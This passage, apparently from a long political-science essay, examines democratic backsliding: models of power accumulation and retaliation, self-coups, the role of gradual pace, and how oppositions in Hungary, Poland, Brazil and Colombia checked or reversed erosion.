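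The result depends on the powers being permanent. If the court could withdraw them after a crisis, it could meet the emergency and still limit the executive. Howell and colleagues mention the dictators of the Roman Republic, who usually held extraordinary powers for six months and then gave them up, until Sulla abused the office and Julius Caesar made the Senate name him dictator for life. Modern time limits can fail less visibly, through repeated renewal. El Salvador's legislature declared a thirty-day state of emergency in March 2022 and then renewed it month after month.

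The proof also assumes that some emergencies could be so severe that the court would rather grant the executive full authority permanently than deny it. If no emergency could be that severe, the executive might stop before reaching full authority. This is a strong assumption, because few real judges would give up every limit on a government to get through one crisis.

An executive who expects to lose the next election might want limits on power that will also bind a successor. Howell and colleagues find that this stops an executive from gaining full authority only if holding office is a serious electoral disadvantage, which they consider very unlikely in the United States. Such a disadvantage may be more common elsewhere. Democracy Paradox's *Luis Schiumerini on Incumbency Bias* (2025) discusses research showing that holding office can lose politicians votes, for example in Argentine provincial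 and local politics. But a leader who expects to lose also has more reason to subvert democracy to stay in office, as on Luo and Przeworski's second path, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

New powers can also make supporters more loyal. Grillo and colleagues describe a model by William Howell and Stephane Wolton in which legally expanded powers pass to whoever wins the next election. Voters who lean towards the incumbent then have an extra reason to keep the incumbent in office, because a rival would inherit those powers.

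In Howell, Shepsle and Wolton's model, packing a court has a short-term drawback because judges who expect more compliant successors become stricter while they still can. This fits Hungary, where the Constitutional Court kept annulling laws until its older judges lost their majority, although judges who simply disagreed with Fidesz would have done the same.

### Restraint through fear of revenge

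Politicians may leave the rules alone because their rivals could retaliate. In *Democracy by Deterrence*, Helmke, Kroeger and Paine (2021) model two parties that have an equal chance of winning each election as long as neither tilts the rules. The party in office can tilt them as far as the law allows. Once either party does so, both do it whenever they can. According to Grillo and colleagues, restraint lasts only if the law gives both parties little and roughly equal room to tilt elections.

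Suppose the law would let either party raise its chance of re-election to 70 percent. The first party to tilt the rules benefits first, but its rival will eventually win and use the same advantage. In the long run each holds office half the time, as it would have if both had shown restraint, and both have to live with a permanent fight over the rules. Now suppose one party can raise its chance to 80 percent and the other only to 55. The favoured party would hold office about 69 percent of the time even if both tilted the rules as far as they could, so the threat of retaliation no longer deters it.

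A law can favour one party without mentioning parties. American states cannot single out Democrats, but they can require photo identification, bar people with past felony convictions from voting, and draw districts that concentrate urban voters in a few seats. These rules disproportionately burden groups that now mostly vote Democratic. In the University of Rochester's *Why don’t all politicians resort to antidemocratic tactics to stay in power?*, Kroeger explains that Republicans would gain less from such tactics if race and party were less closely linked.

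The redistricting fight of 2025 fits this model only in part. The University of Rochester article describes Democrats as largely powerless to retaliate against gerrymandering, but California answered Texas's new map with one designed to win Democrats about as many seats. Still, the threat of retaliation had not stopped Texas. Redrawing the map was also harder for California's Democrats, because they needed voters to set aside one drawn by an independent commission, while the Texas legislature could act alone.

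An advantage in one institution can also spread to others. *When Strong Institutions Undermine Strong Democracies* (Helmke and Paine 2022) starts from the US Senate, where every state has two seats and Republicans benefit from their strength in small rural states. Because the Senate confirms federal judges, this advantage extends to the courts. In 2016 a Republican Senate refused to consider President Obama's nominee for the Supreme Court, and Neil Gorsuch took the seat the following year. In 2019 Gorsuch joined the 5–4 majority that barred federal courts from striking down electoral maps for being too partisan, which removed one obstacle to the maps of 2025.

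But an advantage does not guarantee permanent control, and Democrats had a narrow Senate majority when Helmke and Paine wrote. Both parties had also weakened the filibuster, which in effect requires 60 of 100 votes. Democrats ended it for lower-court nominees in 2013, and Republicans did the same for Supreme Court nominees in 2017. Each party could cite the other's conduct as justification, as the deterrence model would predict once restraint has broken down.

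### How captured institutions enabled later steps

Control of one institution clearly helped governments take later steps in several countries.

| Country | What the government controlled | What this made possible |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Two-thirds of parliament from 2010 | Choosing constitutional judges, who in 2020 upheld the exemption of a pro-government media merger from review |
| Turkey | The board that appoints judges, from 2014 | Shaping the top courts, whose members sit on the electoral board that annulled Istanbul's mayoral election in 2019 |
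| Venezuela | The legislature until January 2016 | Appointing thirteen supreme court judges after losing the December 2015 election, before the court blocked the new legislature |
| Bolivia | Two-thirds of the legislature, which selected the candidates for the constitutional court | A 2017 ruling that let President Evo Morales run again, although voters had refused this in a referendum in 2016 |

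Political Violence at a Glance's *The Anatomy of Backsliding* describes Hungary's legislature as the platform for the rest of Orbán's changes. Venezuela best fits the idea that a government becomes harder to remove over time. Voters there gave the opposition control of one institution, but the government still controlled enough of the others to make that victory almost useless.

The same cases show that incumbents can lose despite their accumulated advantages. The annulment in Istanbul led to a larger defeat for Erdoğan's party. In Bolivia, a disputed election was followed by mass protests and a police mutiny, and Morales resigned in November 2019 when the head of the army urged him to go. Law and Justice lost power in Poland in 2023 despite its control of public television and the Constitutional Tribunal, and Orbán lost in 2026 under electoral rules his party had written.

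These examples suggest that φ combines two kinds of advantage. The first, which includes friendly television and favourable districts, wins votes or seats, but a sufficiently unpopular government can still lose. The second, control over the count, the courts and the security forces, can keep a government in power after it has lost. Maduro relied on the second kind in Venezuela's 2024 election. Morales had a friendly court but lost the police. A government can spend years building the first kind without gaining much of the second.

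Voters' beliefs about their chances also matter. In the European Center for Populism Studies' *Prof. Corrales*, the political scientist Javier Corrales argues that leaders try to convince people that resistance is futile, although even heavily rigged elections can leave room for competition. If voters overestimate φ and stay home, they give the incumbent an advantage that captured institutions alone could not have provided. Przeworski also sees limits to the process. In the center's *Professor Przeworski*, he argues that democracy lasts because elections settle conflicts for a time, and that erosion remains subject to this logic.

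### Mistakes, allies and successors

The models assume that leaders and their opponents foresee the consequences of their choices. Real opponents make mistakes that no captured institution forces on them, as Venezuela's opposition did with its 2005 boycott. In *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown?*, Cleary and Öztürk compared Bolivia, Ecuador, Thailand, Turkey and Venezuela and concluded that the opposition's decisions significantly affected whether democracy broke down. A rising φ therefore describes the opposition's difficulties better than it predicts the outcome.

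Most of these models also treat the government as a single actor, but its allies can turn on it. After Turkey's 2010 referendum, followers of the preacher Fethullah Gülen, then allied with Erdoğan's party, gained influence over the judiciary. The alliance had collapsed by 2013, and that December prosecutors widely linked to the movement opened a corruption investigation that reached the families of several ministers. The government's first capture of the courts had strengthened people who now threatened it, and its 2014 law on the judicial board was partly an attempt to remove them. Grillo and colleagues do describe one model in which the leader's own party can act as a check, but it is less likely to do so when the leader is charismatic, because the party would probably lose the next election if it removed a popular leader.

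A successor can use accumulated power against the leader who built it. Ecuador's Rafael Correa supported his former vice president, Lenín Moreno, in the 2017 election and expected to keep his influence. Moreno won, broke with Correa within months and called the 2018 referendum that restored term limits. The referendum also let Moreno's government replace the council that appointed many oversight officials, which had given Correa influence over supposedly independent offices.

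## Is the slow pace itself what defeats correction?

Much of what protects a backsliding leader would also protect one who moved fast. Partisans would still prefer their own side, and mayors could still threaten people's jobs. The comparison with AI holds only if slowness itself makes correction harder, because people could gradually lose control to AI without any party loyalty or captured parliament.

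### One cause among three

Haggard and Kaufman's *Backsliding* (2021) examines sixteen countries where elected leaders weakened democracy, including Venezuela, Russia, Poland and the United States, and gives three causes. Polarization reduces support for the political centre, which helps leaders with autocratic aims win office. Control of the legislature then lets them change laws and fill courts and agencies with loyalists. The third cause is that the leaders proceed gradually.

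Haggard and Kaufman think gradualism helps leaders in two ways. Weakening one institution leaves fewer obstacles to attacking the next, and small, legally ambiguous steps leave opponents confused and divided. Only the second depends on moving slowly, since a leader who captured a court in a week could use it just as well as one who took three years.

Russia shows how gradual change can mislead even experts. Vladimir Putin's government forced the main independent news channel under state control in 2000 and 2001. In 2002 a new law let it suspend parties and civic groups it accused of terrorism, and in 2004 it ended the election of regional governors. Michael McFaul, later a US ambassador to Moscow and a persistent critic of Putin, saw the danger in a 2001 book that Haggard and Kaufman quote, but he thought no important actor yet had a major incentive to abandon elections and the constitution.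 An earlier warning might have changed little, though, because Haggard and Kaufman doubt that anyone could have stopped Putin in those early years, when Russian liberals were weak and a strong economy made him popular.

Haggard and Kaufman define backsliding as incremental, so their sixteen cases include no fast ones for comparison and cannot show how much gradualism matters. The countries did vary in how far they fell, and that depended heavily on how strong their democracies were at the start. Eight of the eleven that began with weaker institutions became authoritarian. None of the five stronger democracies clearly did, although Hungary had slipped just below the threshold in the newest data. Haggard and Kaufman acknowledge that firmer claims about gradualism would require a closer study of when leaders introduced each measure.

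### The same six violations in a different order

Yeung designed an experiment to test how voters react as violations accumulate, and registered the main analysis in advance. In January 2024, 4,234 Americans imagined a governor of their own state who belonged to their party (or a randomly chosen one, for independents) and shared their views on school funding, taxes, immigration and marijuana. They read about six actions the governor took, each three months apart. After each one, they said whether they would vote to remove the governor in a recall election, which some states allow before a term ends.

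Yeung had earlier asked 1,568 other people how much various violations would harm democracy. Of the six used in the experiment, they rated a proposal to abolish the state's bipartisan election commission the most harmful, at 68 on a scale from 0 to 100, and one to stop election officials from accepting money from non-partisan charities the least harmful, at 50. The other four were a partisan redrawing of districts, rule by executive order, a ban on rallies by the other party's extremists, and supervision of criminal investigations into politicians.

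One group read about the violations from mildest to worst, another from worst to mildest, and a third in an irregular order. A fourth group read about six decisions that were controversial but democratic, such as vetoing a bill or delaying the budget.

| What the group read | Extra chance of turning against the governor in any round, compared with the fourth group | Never voted for removal |
|---|---|---|
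| Controversial but democratic decisions | – | 40 percent |
| Violations, mildest first | 37 percent | 18–19 percent |
| Violations, irregular order | 43 percent | 18–19 percent |
| Violations, worst first | 81 percent | 18–19 percent |

The middle column is an average over six rounds, and the order of the violations mattered most in the early ones. After one action, 52 percent of the worst-first group voted for removal, compared with 30 percent of the mildest-first group. After two actions, 68 percent and 46 percent had voted for removal at least once. By the sixth, the two groups had converged, so the order changed how soon people turned against the governor but had little effect on how many eventually did.

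Yeung had expected steady escalation to protect the governor best, but it did no better than the irregular order. The governor seems to have benefited simply from not starting with the worst violation. Opening with a severe one to lower expectations, a tactic related to the one in Grillo and Prato's model, backfired. (Their leader partly retreats, however, while Yeung's governor kept committing new violations.)

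More than four in five of Yeung's respondents voted at least once to remove a governor from their own side who had violated democratic principles, whereas only about 13 percent of a candidate's partisan supporters defected in Graham and Svolik's experiment. But the violations account for only about 21 percentage points of Yeung's result, because 60 percent of the fourth group voted to remove a governor who had broken no democratic rule. The four-in-five figure also includes people who voted for removal once and changed their minds in a later round.

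The two experiments also offered different choices. Graham and Svolik's respondents could usually punish their party's candidate only by electing someone from the other party, while Yeung's could remove the governor without choosing a successor. Real recalls are rarely that easy. When Californians recalled their Democratic governor, Gray Davis, in 2003, they replaced him with a Republican. In Yeung's experiment, a large increase (one standard deviation) in hostility to the other party went with a rise of only two to five percentage points in the chance of never voting for removal. The contrast suggests that supporters' dislike of the alternative protects leaders more than careful escalation does, although the experiments differ in other ways too.

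Yeung's governor was also easier to reject than a real one. Respondents had no personal attachment to an invented politician, and they read neutral descriptions without the kind of justification that made Clayton's respondents less likely to see a threat.

The experiment is better evidence about order than about pace. Every group read about six actions spaced three months apart, so nobody saw them happen all at once or over ten years. Respondents also read about all fifteen months of events in a single survey, with no other news in between. They had little chance to forget the first violation before they reached the sixth, and forgetting is one of the main ways a slow pace might protect a leader.

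The governor in the survey could not weaken the recall. In the mildest-first group, most voters on the governor's own side had still not voted for removal after two actions. This delay did not make removal harder, because voters could use the same recall a few months later. A real governor might have spent those months changing the rules for recalls or replacing the officials who run them.

### Sudden seizures of power

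Most sudden attacks on democracy have succeeded, which suggests that slowness is not the main obstacle to correction. Chin and Wright (2024), writing in Asia Times, count 46 self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945. In a self-coup, a sitting leader acts illegally against other parts of the state, such as the courts or parliament, to gain power or stay in office longer. More than four in five of these attempts succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coups.

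Slower erosion succeeds about as often as self-coups do, judging by the share of declines in Nord and Lindberg's count that ended in breakdown. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because Nord and Lindberg's count includes some sudden seizures of power and a self-coup can succeed without ending democracy. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) also found large discrepancies among earlier datasets of self-coups. Its own list has 147 between 1950 and 2022, including those by unelected leaders.

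Leaders also choose when to attempt a self-coup, and most of them probably try only when they expect to win. Many others may hold back because they expect soldiers and crowds to resist. The high success rate therefore shows that an obvious attack often goes uncorrected, but not that acting suddenly carries no risk for the leader.

Peru had two such attempts thirty years apart. On 5 April 1992 President Alberto Fujimori announced on television that he was dissolving Congress, where his party held a minority of seats, and sent tanks into the streets of Lima. The army backed him, and polls found that around 80 percent of Peruvians approved. He was re-elected in 1995. On 7 December 2022 President Pedro Castillo also went on television to dissolve Congress, hours before it was due to vote on his removal. The armed forces refused to support him. Congress removed him that afternoon with 101 of its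 130 votes, and the police arrested him.

Fujimori and Castillo both tried to dissolve Peru's Congress suddenly and publicly, so speed cannot explain why only Castillo failed. Fujimori had the support of the army and most of the public, while Castillo had neither.

In South Korea, suddenness clearly helped the defenders. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December 2024. His decree, quoted in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience*, banned all political activity, including parliament's. Nobody had to work out what the president intended, and members of the National Assembly knew where to go. According to *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration*, Yoon told special forces to block a vote on lifting martial law, and the speaker had to climb a wall to get into the building.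 All 190 members present voted to end martial law, and at about 4:30 a.m. Yoon said he would comply.

But Yoon also lacked the legislative control that Haggard and Kaufman consider essential, since opposition parties held 192 of the 300 seats. The case therefore cannot show how a quick attack would have fared with a friendly parliament. GIGA, a German research institute, argues that a less amateurish attempt might have succeeded, partly because key military commanders were loyal to Yoon.

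The shock did not end party loyalty either. Only 18 of the 108 lawmakers in Yoon's party voted to end martial law, although some may have been unable to reach the chamber. Four days later, most of the party boycotted the first impeachment vote, which failed. The second passed a week later, with votes from at least twelve defectors.

Donald Trump is on Chin and Wright's list too, for trying to overturn the 2020 election. That attempt was highly visible and it failed, but voters still returned him to office four years later.

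### The United States since 2025

Trump's second term is a case of an elected leader moving unusually fast without closing the legislature. According to the V-Dem Institute, the United States' liberal democracy score fell by 24 percent in one year, and its rank dropped from 20th to 51st of 179 countries. *Losing Liberal Democracy* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) quotes V-Dem's founder, Staffan Lindberg, as saying that Viktor Orbán took about four years to suppress democratic institutions to the same extent, and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan about ten. However, the United States started from a higher level than Hungary or Turkey, and it still scored well above Hungary after the fall.

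This case does not isolate the effect of speed either, because the other two causes were present. Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress and mostly supported the president. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) traces Trump's effort to centralise power to a strategy of constantly inflaming his core supporters and treating opponents as extremists.

Within weeks, district judges had begun to block executive orders across the country. But in June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that they could not issue nationwide injunctions, and it paused many other rulings against the administration. It did not always side with Trump, and in early 2026 it ruled against his tariffs.

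Fast action gave judges obvious targets, but it could also do its damage before a court finished deciding. In July 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration go ahead with mass layoffs at the Department of Education while a lawsuit over them continued. Even if the employees eventually won, the department would by then have spent months without them. A slower administration would have given judges more time, but gradual erosion makes it hard to see when to act, and fewer cases might have looked urgent.

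Organisers said that nearly seven million people joined the "No Kings" demonstrations of October 2025. In the European Center for Populism Studies' *When Institutions Fail, Protest Becomes the Last Line of Democratic Defense*, Thomas Carothers describes protest as a check that can remain when courts and the media have weakened. But large protests also took place against governments that moved more slowly, as in Turkey in 2013 and Hungary in 2025, so the size of the American protests is weak evidence that people were reacting to speed. Speed also did not unite the opposition immediately, since Democrats in Congress agreed to threaten a shutdown only after the killings in Minneapolis.

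Voters had their first nationwide chance to respond in the November 2026 midterm elections. Democrats took seven Senate seats from Republicans and won both chambers, with at least 54 seats in the Senate and about 255 in the House (Mesa, 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). The result ended the president's control of the legislature, which had made the rapid erosion easier.

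But voters may have punished Republicans for other reasons. PBS News' *Trump says Democrats 'did a good job,' blames Republican candidates* (2026) links the result to high living costs, the war with Iran and tariffs. The president's party also loses House seats in almost every midterm. In 2018, after Trump had moved more slowly for two years, Democrats won 235 House seats but lost seats in the Senate. Their larger victory in 2026 could reflect anger at faster erosion, but the war and higher prices could explain it just as well.

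The timing of the election may have mattered more than the overall pace. Orbán had four years before he next faced the voters, and he used them to rewrite the electoral law. Trump had less than two years, and in the United States the states run elections. He had weakened other checks very quickly but had secured much less control over voting. Republicans in several states redrew districts to protect their majority, but this backfired, according to NPR reporting summarised by Newsroom America in *Democrats Win House and Senate in Midterm Rebuke to Trump* (2026). A leader can therefore move fast by V-Dem's measure and still face an election before gaining control over voting.

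The new Congress will not meet until January 2027, and Democrats lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto or convict an impeached president. CBS News' *2026 midterm election live updates* report that Trump has since ordered a Justice Department investigation over impeachment threats.

### Separating pace from party and parliament

A cleaner comparison would keep the country, the governing party and the parliament the same and change only how abruptly a reform arrives. Poland came fairly close to this in 2017. In July the Law and Justice majority rushed through three laws on the courts, one of which would have retired every Supreme Court judge except those the justice minister chose to keep. Large crowds protested across the country, and President Duda vetoed the Supreme Court law and one of the others. In December he signed revised versions of both, and the protests were smaller.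 The new Supreme Court law lowered the judges' retirement age to 65, which affected more than a third of them.

Poland's government got much of what it wanted once it gave up the most blatant part. This suggests that smaller steps reduce resistance. But the revised laws were also milder and gave President Duda more influence, so he had other reasons to sign them. The change did not fully last, because in 2018 the EU's Court of Justice made Poland reinstate the retired judges.

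On this evidence, the slow pace explains why resistance comes late better than why it fails. In Yeung's experiment, starting with the mildest violation left opposition 22 points lower after two actions, but the difference disappeared while voters still had a fair way to remove the governor. Delay becomes dangerous when the leader can use it to take that power away, which usually requires a cooperative legislature or court. Party loyalty can then protect the leader even after everyone understands what is happening. Slowness is probably a secondary cause of failure that does most of its harm in combination with party loyalty and a cooperative legislature or court.

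No existing study can quantify how much the slow pace contributes to the failure of correction. In a better experiment, researchers would interview the same people over several months, showing some of them all six violations at once and others one violation at a time. They could also give some respondents a rival candidate from the other party and, for others, make removal harder after each violation. If support for removal fell mainly when the violations were spread out, slowness itself would be to blame. If it fell only when there was a rival candidate, that would point to partisanship. Making removal progressively harder would show how much damage voters suffer by waiting.

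It is hard to measure the effect of pace by comparing countries, because leaders choose their own pace. Fidesz could move fast in 2010 because it had two-thirds of parliament, while leaders with stronger opponents may have to go slowly. Slow attempts would then fail more often because of that opposition, and a simple comparison would understate how much slowness helps leaders. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by studying delays that leaders did not choose. For example, some constitutions require voters to decide on each amendment separately, while Turkey's government could put 26 amendments to voters as a single package in 2010.

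## What ended erosion where it ended, and what could not be undone?

Fidesz lost power in Hungary on 12 April 2026, after sixteen years, to Tisza, a party that few Hungarians had heard of three years earlier. Tisza won 53 percent of the list vote and 141 of the 199 seats, while Fidesz won 39 percent and 52 seats. Viktor Orbán, the leader of Fidesz, conceded on election night. Tisza's leader, Péter Magyar, had worked inside the system as a diplomat and an executive in state companies, and had been married to Orbán's justice minister, according to Global Rift's newsletter article *Can Hungary Undo Orbánism Without Copying It?* (2026). He broke with Fidesz in early 2024, when a scandal over a pardon brought down Hungary's president.

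Tisza turned 53 percent of the vote into 71 percent of the seats because Fidesz had written an electoral law that rewards the largest party. The constitutional scholar Wojciech Sadurski points out that the result almost mirrors 2022, when Fidesz won 68 percent of the seats with 54 percent of the vote (Sadurski (2026), in *Special Feature*, for both sets of figures). Tisza won about nine in ten of the single-member districts. The law then added the surplus votes of Tisza's winning candidates to the party's national list, a rule that the German Marshall Fund's *Magyar Beat Orbán at His Own Electoral Game* calls winner compensation.

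If seats had been allocated in strict proportion to the vote, Tisza would have won about 106, enough to govern but far short of the 133 needed to amend the constitution. Orbán would therefore have lost even without the extra seats the electoral system gave Tisza, but those seats gave his successor the power to undo what he had built.

### Which explanations of Orbán's defeat have evidence?

A single challenger was not enough to defeat Orbán. In the 2022 election, held under nearly the same rules, six opposition parties agreed on one candidate for prime minister and one in each district, and they lost heavily. A single challenger may still have been necessary, since Hungary votes in one round and a divided opposition would have lost many districts.

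By 2026 the economy had also stagnated after a burst of inflation, the EU was withholding money, the challenger came from outside the old opposition parties, and he had an organisation in the countryside. These four changes happened within the same few years, so we cannot tell from one election how much each of them mattered. *A Hungarian playbook for defeating populists?* (2026) warns against commentary that reduces the result to one secret technique.

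Discontent over corruption and the economy is the best-supported explanation for Fidesz's losses, because voters named it in surveys. Turnout figures also suggest that many of the party's own voters left it. Turnout rose from about 70 percent to 79 while Fidesz's share of the vote fell from 54 percent to 39, so its share of all eligible voters fell from roughly 38 percent to 31, a loss of nearly a fifth. Poland's Law and Justice lost only about a twentieth of its votes in 2023.

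There is good evidence about what the rural organisation did, but less about how many votes it won. *How Civil Society Defeated Orbán* (Folsz, 2026) describes more than 2,500 local groups, called Tisza Islands, that formed within eighteen months. They campaigned, paid for much of the campaign themselves and did local charity work. Magyar also visited about 700 places, and in Democracy Paradox's *Kim Lane Scheppele on Hungary’s Narrow Path Back to Democracy* (2026), the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele says the areas he visited changed sides. But Tisza won almost everywhere, so this doesn't show that the visits made the difference.

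The Islands' most important effect may have been to reduce fear. In *Dr. Folsz*, an interview with Gultasli, Folsz says that opposition politicians gave two main reasons for their side's weakness, fear of retaliation and Fidesz's control of the media. Supporters could lose their jobs or face tax audits of their businesses. Members of an Island could choose how visible to be, and most had no formal tie to Tisza. Tisza also led the polls for about a year and a half before the election, and a threat to punish someone next year is less frightening if the government may be gone by then. Lawyers at the Hungarian Helsinki Committee told Folsz that they saw more retaliatory firings after Tisza appeared, so people were not simply responding to a milder government.

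The effect of EU pressure is the hardest to judge. For more than a decade, EU funds had helped pay for the contracts that kept business owners loyal to Fidesz. EU governments froze €6.3 billion in December 2022, eight months after Orbán's fourth consecutive victory, and the European Commission held back more. The loss of funds probably deepened the stagnation, and it let Magyar promise to get the money released. But Orbán could blame Brussels for the shortage, and no study has separated the effect of the freeze from those of inflation and bad management.

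Other explanations are that Fidesz misjudged voters. Its campaign attacked Ukraine and the EU while voters worried about everyday costs, according to Eurac Research's *A revolution at the ballot box?*. *The Desire for Change Swept Away the Orbán Regime*, an analysis by the Budapest research institute Political Capital, describes a government trapped in its own information bubble. This is plausible, since a leader who controls the media may stop hearing bad news, but it is conjecture about what Orbán believed.

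Few of these explanations involve anger about the courts. Halmai (2026) argues in *A Constitutional Moment in Hungary?* that the dismantling of liberal democracy was not the main reason for Orbán's defeat. Chatham House's *Hungary election* (2026) leaves open how far voters rejected his model along with his government. Many of the Hungarians whose votes stopped the erosion were therefore voting mainly for other reasons.

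### Poland, Brazil and an early block in Colombia

An opposition can win without uniting, as Poland's did in October 2023. Its three separate lists won 248 of the 460 seats between them, because Poland's proportional system penalises division less than Hungary's does. The EU had also withheld tens of billions of euros from Poland, and again there is no clear measure of how this affected voters.

In Brazil, institutions that President Jair Bolsonaro had never captured protected a very close election result. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, with a former conservative rival as his running mate, beat him in October 2022 by 50.9 percent to 49.1. Bolsonaro had claimed for years that the voting machines were unsafe. But he had appointed only two of the eleven Supreme Court judges and had no disciplined majority in Congress, and the electoral court announced the result on election night. His supporters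 stormed the main government buildings in January 2023. That June the electoral court barred him from office until 2030, and in September 2025 the Supreme Court sentenced him to 27 years in prison for plotting a coup.

Colombia stopped an attempt much earlier. President Álvaro Uribe had an approval rating of around 70 percent and had already changed the constitution to win a second term. His supporters collected millions of signatures for a referendum on a third, and Congress approved it. In February 2010 the Constitutional Court struck down the referendum law by seven votes to two. It found that the signature campaign had spent about six times the legal limit and that Congress had altered the question after people had signed. It also held that a third term would damage the constitution's basic structure. The constitution staggered the terms of judges and other officials so that no president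 would choose most of them, but a president in office for twelve years could have done so.

Uribe accepted the ruling and left office that August. The same court had allowed his second term in 2005, so allowing one expansion of power did not commit it to the next. One reason it could still refuse was that the president drew up the shortlists for only three of its nine seats. In Bolivia, where the governing party had selected the candidates for the court, the judges let Evo Morales run again.

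### Survival through incumbents' mistakes

In *Democracy in Trouble*, Williamson, Akor and Edgell paired democracies that survived erosion with ones that broke down, because successful cases can mislead when they aren't compared with failures. They started from 75 finished declines in V-Dem's data and removed those that lasted less than three years or began with a coup or a similar seizure of power. Democracy survived in seven of the 35 that remained, compared with three of the 40 they removed. (Slow erosion may look more survivable here partly because quick collapses were removed as short episodes.) They then dropped two of the seven survivors that did not fit their definition of executive aggrandizement, and matched each of the other five with a breakdown that began at about the same time and from a similar level of democracy.

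| Democracy survived | Democracy broke down | What cost the survivor's leader power |
|---|---|---|
| India, 1971–75 | Sri Lanka, 1970–83 | Indira Gandhi overestimated her popularity after emergency rule and lost an election |
| Bulgaria, 2001–18 | India, 2000–17 | Corruption scandals and poor results under Boyko Borisov |
| Ecuador, 2007–13 | Turkey, 2005–13 | Rafael Correa stood aside for an ally who turned against him |
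| South Korea, 2008–14 | Hungary, 2006–18 | Park Geun-hye's corrupt dealings with a confidante led to her impeachment |
| Slovenia, 2011–21 | Hungary, 2006–18 | Corruption scandals and poor results under Janez Janša |

The leaders in both columns used much the same methods. They pressured the media and civil society, and most of them weakened the courts. Williamson and colleagues conclude that democracies often survive because leaders mismanage the economy or steal too openly, then misjudge how much support they have left. Where democracy broke down, leaders more often escaped blame by turning the public against minorities or foreigners. Slovenia is an exception, because Janša used such appeals and still lost.

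This explanation is easy to apply in hindsight, since almost any leader who falls can be said to have blundered. Blunders also do not always save democracy. Sri Lanka's Sirimavo Bandaranaike lost the 1977 election after economic failure, much as Gandhi did, but her successor used a huge majority to dismantle the constitution faster. The study also treats Orbán as a leader who avoided serious errors before 2018. Eight years later he lost over corruption and a weak economy, which suggests that a leader who avoids such errors for a decade can still make them later.

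If the explanation is broadly right, time helps a democracy partly because its leader has longer to govern badly or corruptly. This supports the reply about AI less than it first appears to, because Davidson expects people to use the time to understand the problem and respond to it. Understanding did play some part, since in all five surviving democracies journalists exposed the mismanagement or corruption and people then protested in large numbers.

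### What oppositions can do

Opponents can also make mistakes, and the political scientist Laura Gamboa argues that their choices help decide the outcome. Her book *Resisting Backsliding* (2022) compares Colombia under Uribe with Venezuela under Hugo Chávez. She distinguishes an opposition's means, which may be inside or outside institutions, from its goals, which may be to block a particular measure or to remove the president before the term ends. The most dangerous combination is trying to remove an elected president by a coup, an indefinite strike or a boycott. This gives the president an excuse for repression, and the opposition loses its reputation abroad and often its seats at home.

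Colombia's opposition had too few votes in Congress to defeat the referendum, so it used procedure to delay the bill and put irregularities on record. The court later relied on some of them. In Venezuela, the opposition lost most of its remaining positions in the state through the failed coup, the general strike and the 2005 boycott. Cleary and Öztürk studied five countries and similarly concluded that attempts to remove a leader by irregular means made breakdown more likely.

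The advice has limits, because an opposition can only use the methods available to it. Colombians could go to court because Uribe had not captured the Constitutional Court. When Venezuela's opposition later turned to elections, the government's judges and electoral officials took its victories away. Hungary's opposition used moderate, lawful methods for sixteen years and lost three parliamentary elections before it won one. Moderation can preserve an opposition's chance of winning, but the opposition may also need an attractive candidate or a failing economy to win.

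Two lines of research help explain how Hungary's opposition could win under rules written to defeat it. Susan Stokes argues in *The Backsliders* (2025) that elected leaders who erode democracy still have to persuade voters, so they put much effort into polarising the public and running down institutions. Javier Corrales's work on Venezuela draws attention to the opposition's condition. Unfair rules greatly benefit a united governing party when its opponents are split or discouraged, but much less once they combine. Some observers asked whether a government that could lose had ever been an autocracy, and RevDem's *The Defeat of Viktor Orbán’s Mafia State* (2026) raises that question about Hungary. The label matters less than Orbán's lack of a friendly army or falsified count to fall back on when Fidesz lost by almost fifteen points.

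### Hungary's first months of repair

Magyar became prime minister on 9 May 2026, and parliament amended the constitution twice within ten weeks. The second amendment passed 139 to 6 on 13 July, while Fidesz boycotted the vote. It ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, a Fidesz appointee, who left office a week later. It also set a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges. Scheppele says on Democracy Paradox that this removed four of them, including the court's president, Péter Polt, who had been Orbán's chief prosecutor.

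| Measure | Whom it affects first | Does it also limit Tisza? |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-year limit for prime ministers, counting past service | Orbán, who can never return to the post | Yes, Magyar can serve no later than 2034 |
| Retirement age for constitutional judges | Judges whom Fidesz chose | Only if their replacements are independent |
| Fewer laws that need a two-thirds majority | Fidesz, which had entrenched its policies | Yes, a successor can repeal more of Tisza's laws |
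| Twelve-year limit for members of parliament, counting past service | Long-serving Fidesz members | Hardly, since members first elected in 2026 have until 2038 |
| Joining the European Public Prosecutor's Office | Anyone who stole EU money under Fidesz | Yes, it can investigate the new government too |

The government also closed the Sovereignty Protection Office and replaced the management of public television. For a time the channel showed films and a message apologising for years of lies. Global Rift reports that by the end of November the EU had released €4.2 billion and lifted its 2022 budget measures.

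The July amendment created an asset recovery office that can take over corruption investigations. Its head, Anna Unger, promises that nobody will stand above the law, as reported in Euronews' *Ungarn* (2026). Prosecutors have also reopened a case, dropped in 2018, over contracts won by a company linked to Orbán's son-in-law. Carothers expects asset recovery to be slow because Fidesz had made much of its corruption legal. Profit from a contract that followed the rules of the time is much harder to reclaim through the courts than stolen money.

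Some losses are already final. Hungary forfeited about €1 billion of the frozen EU money at the end of 2024 because it had not met the conditions within two years. Institutions also need experienced people, many of whom have left or adapted. *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* notes that no new leader arrives with a replacement government or judiciary. It also cites the high relapse rate after such recoveries as a reason for caution.

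### Poland's blocked repair

Poland's new government had a majority in parliament but not the three-fifths needed to override a presidential veto. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, sent bills to reform the judicial council and the Constitutional Tribunal to the Tribunal itself, whose judges Law and Justice had chosen. The captured court could therefore rule on its own reform. In June 2025 Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice supported, narrowly won the presidency, so the government would still face the threat of a veto after Duda left.

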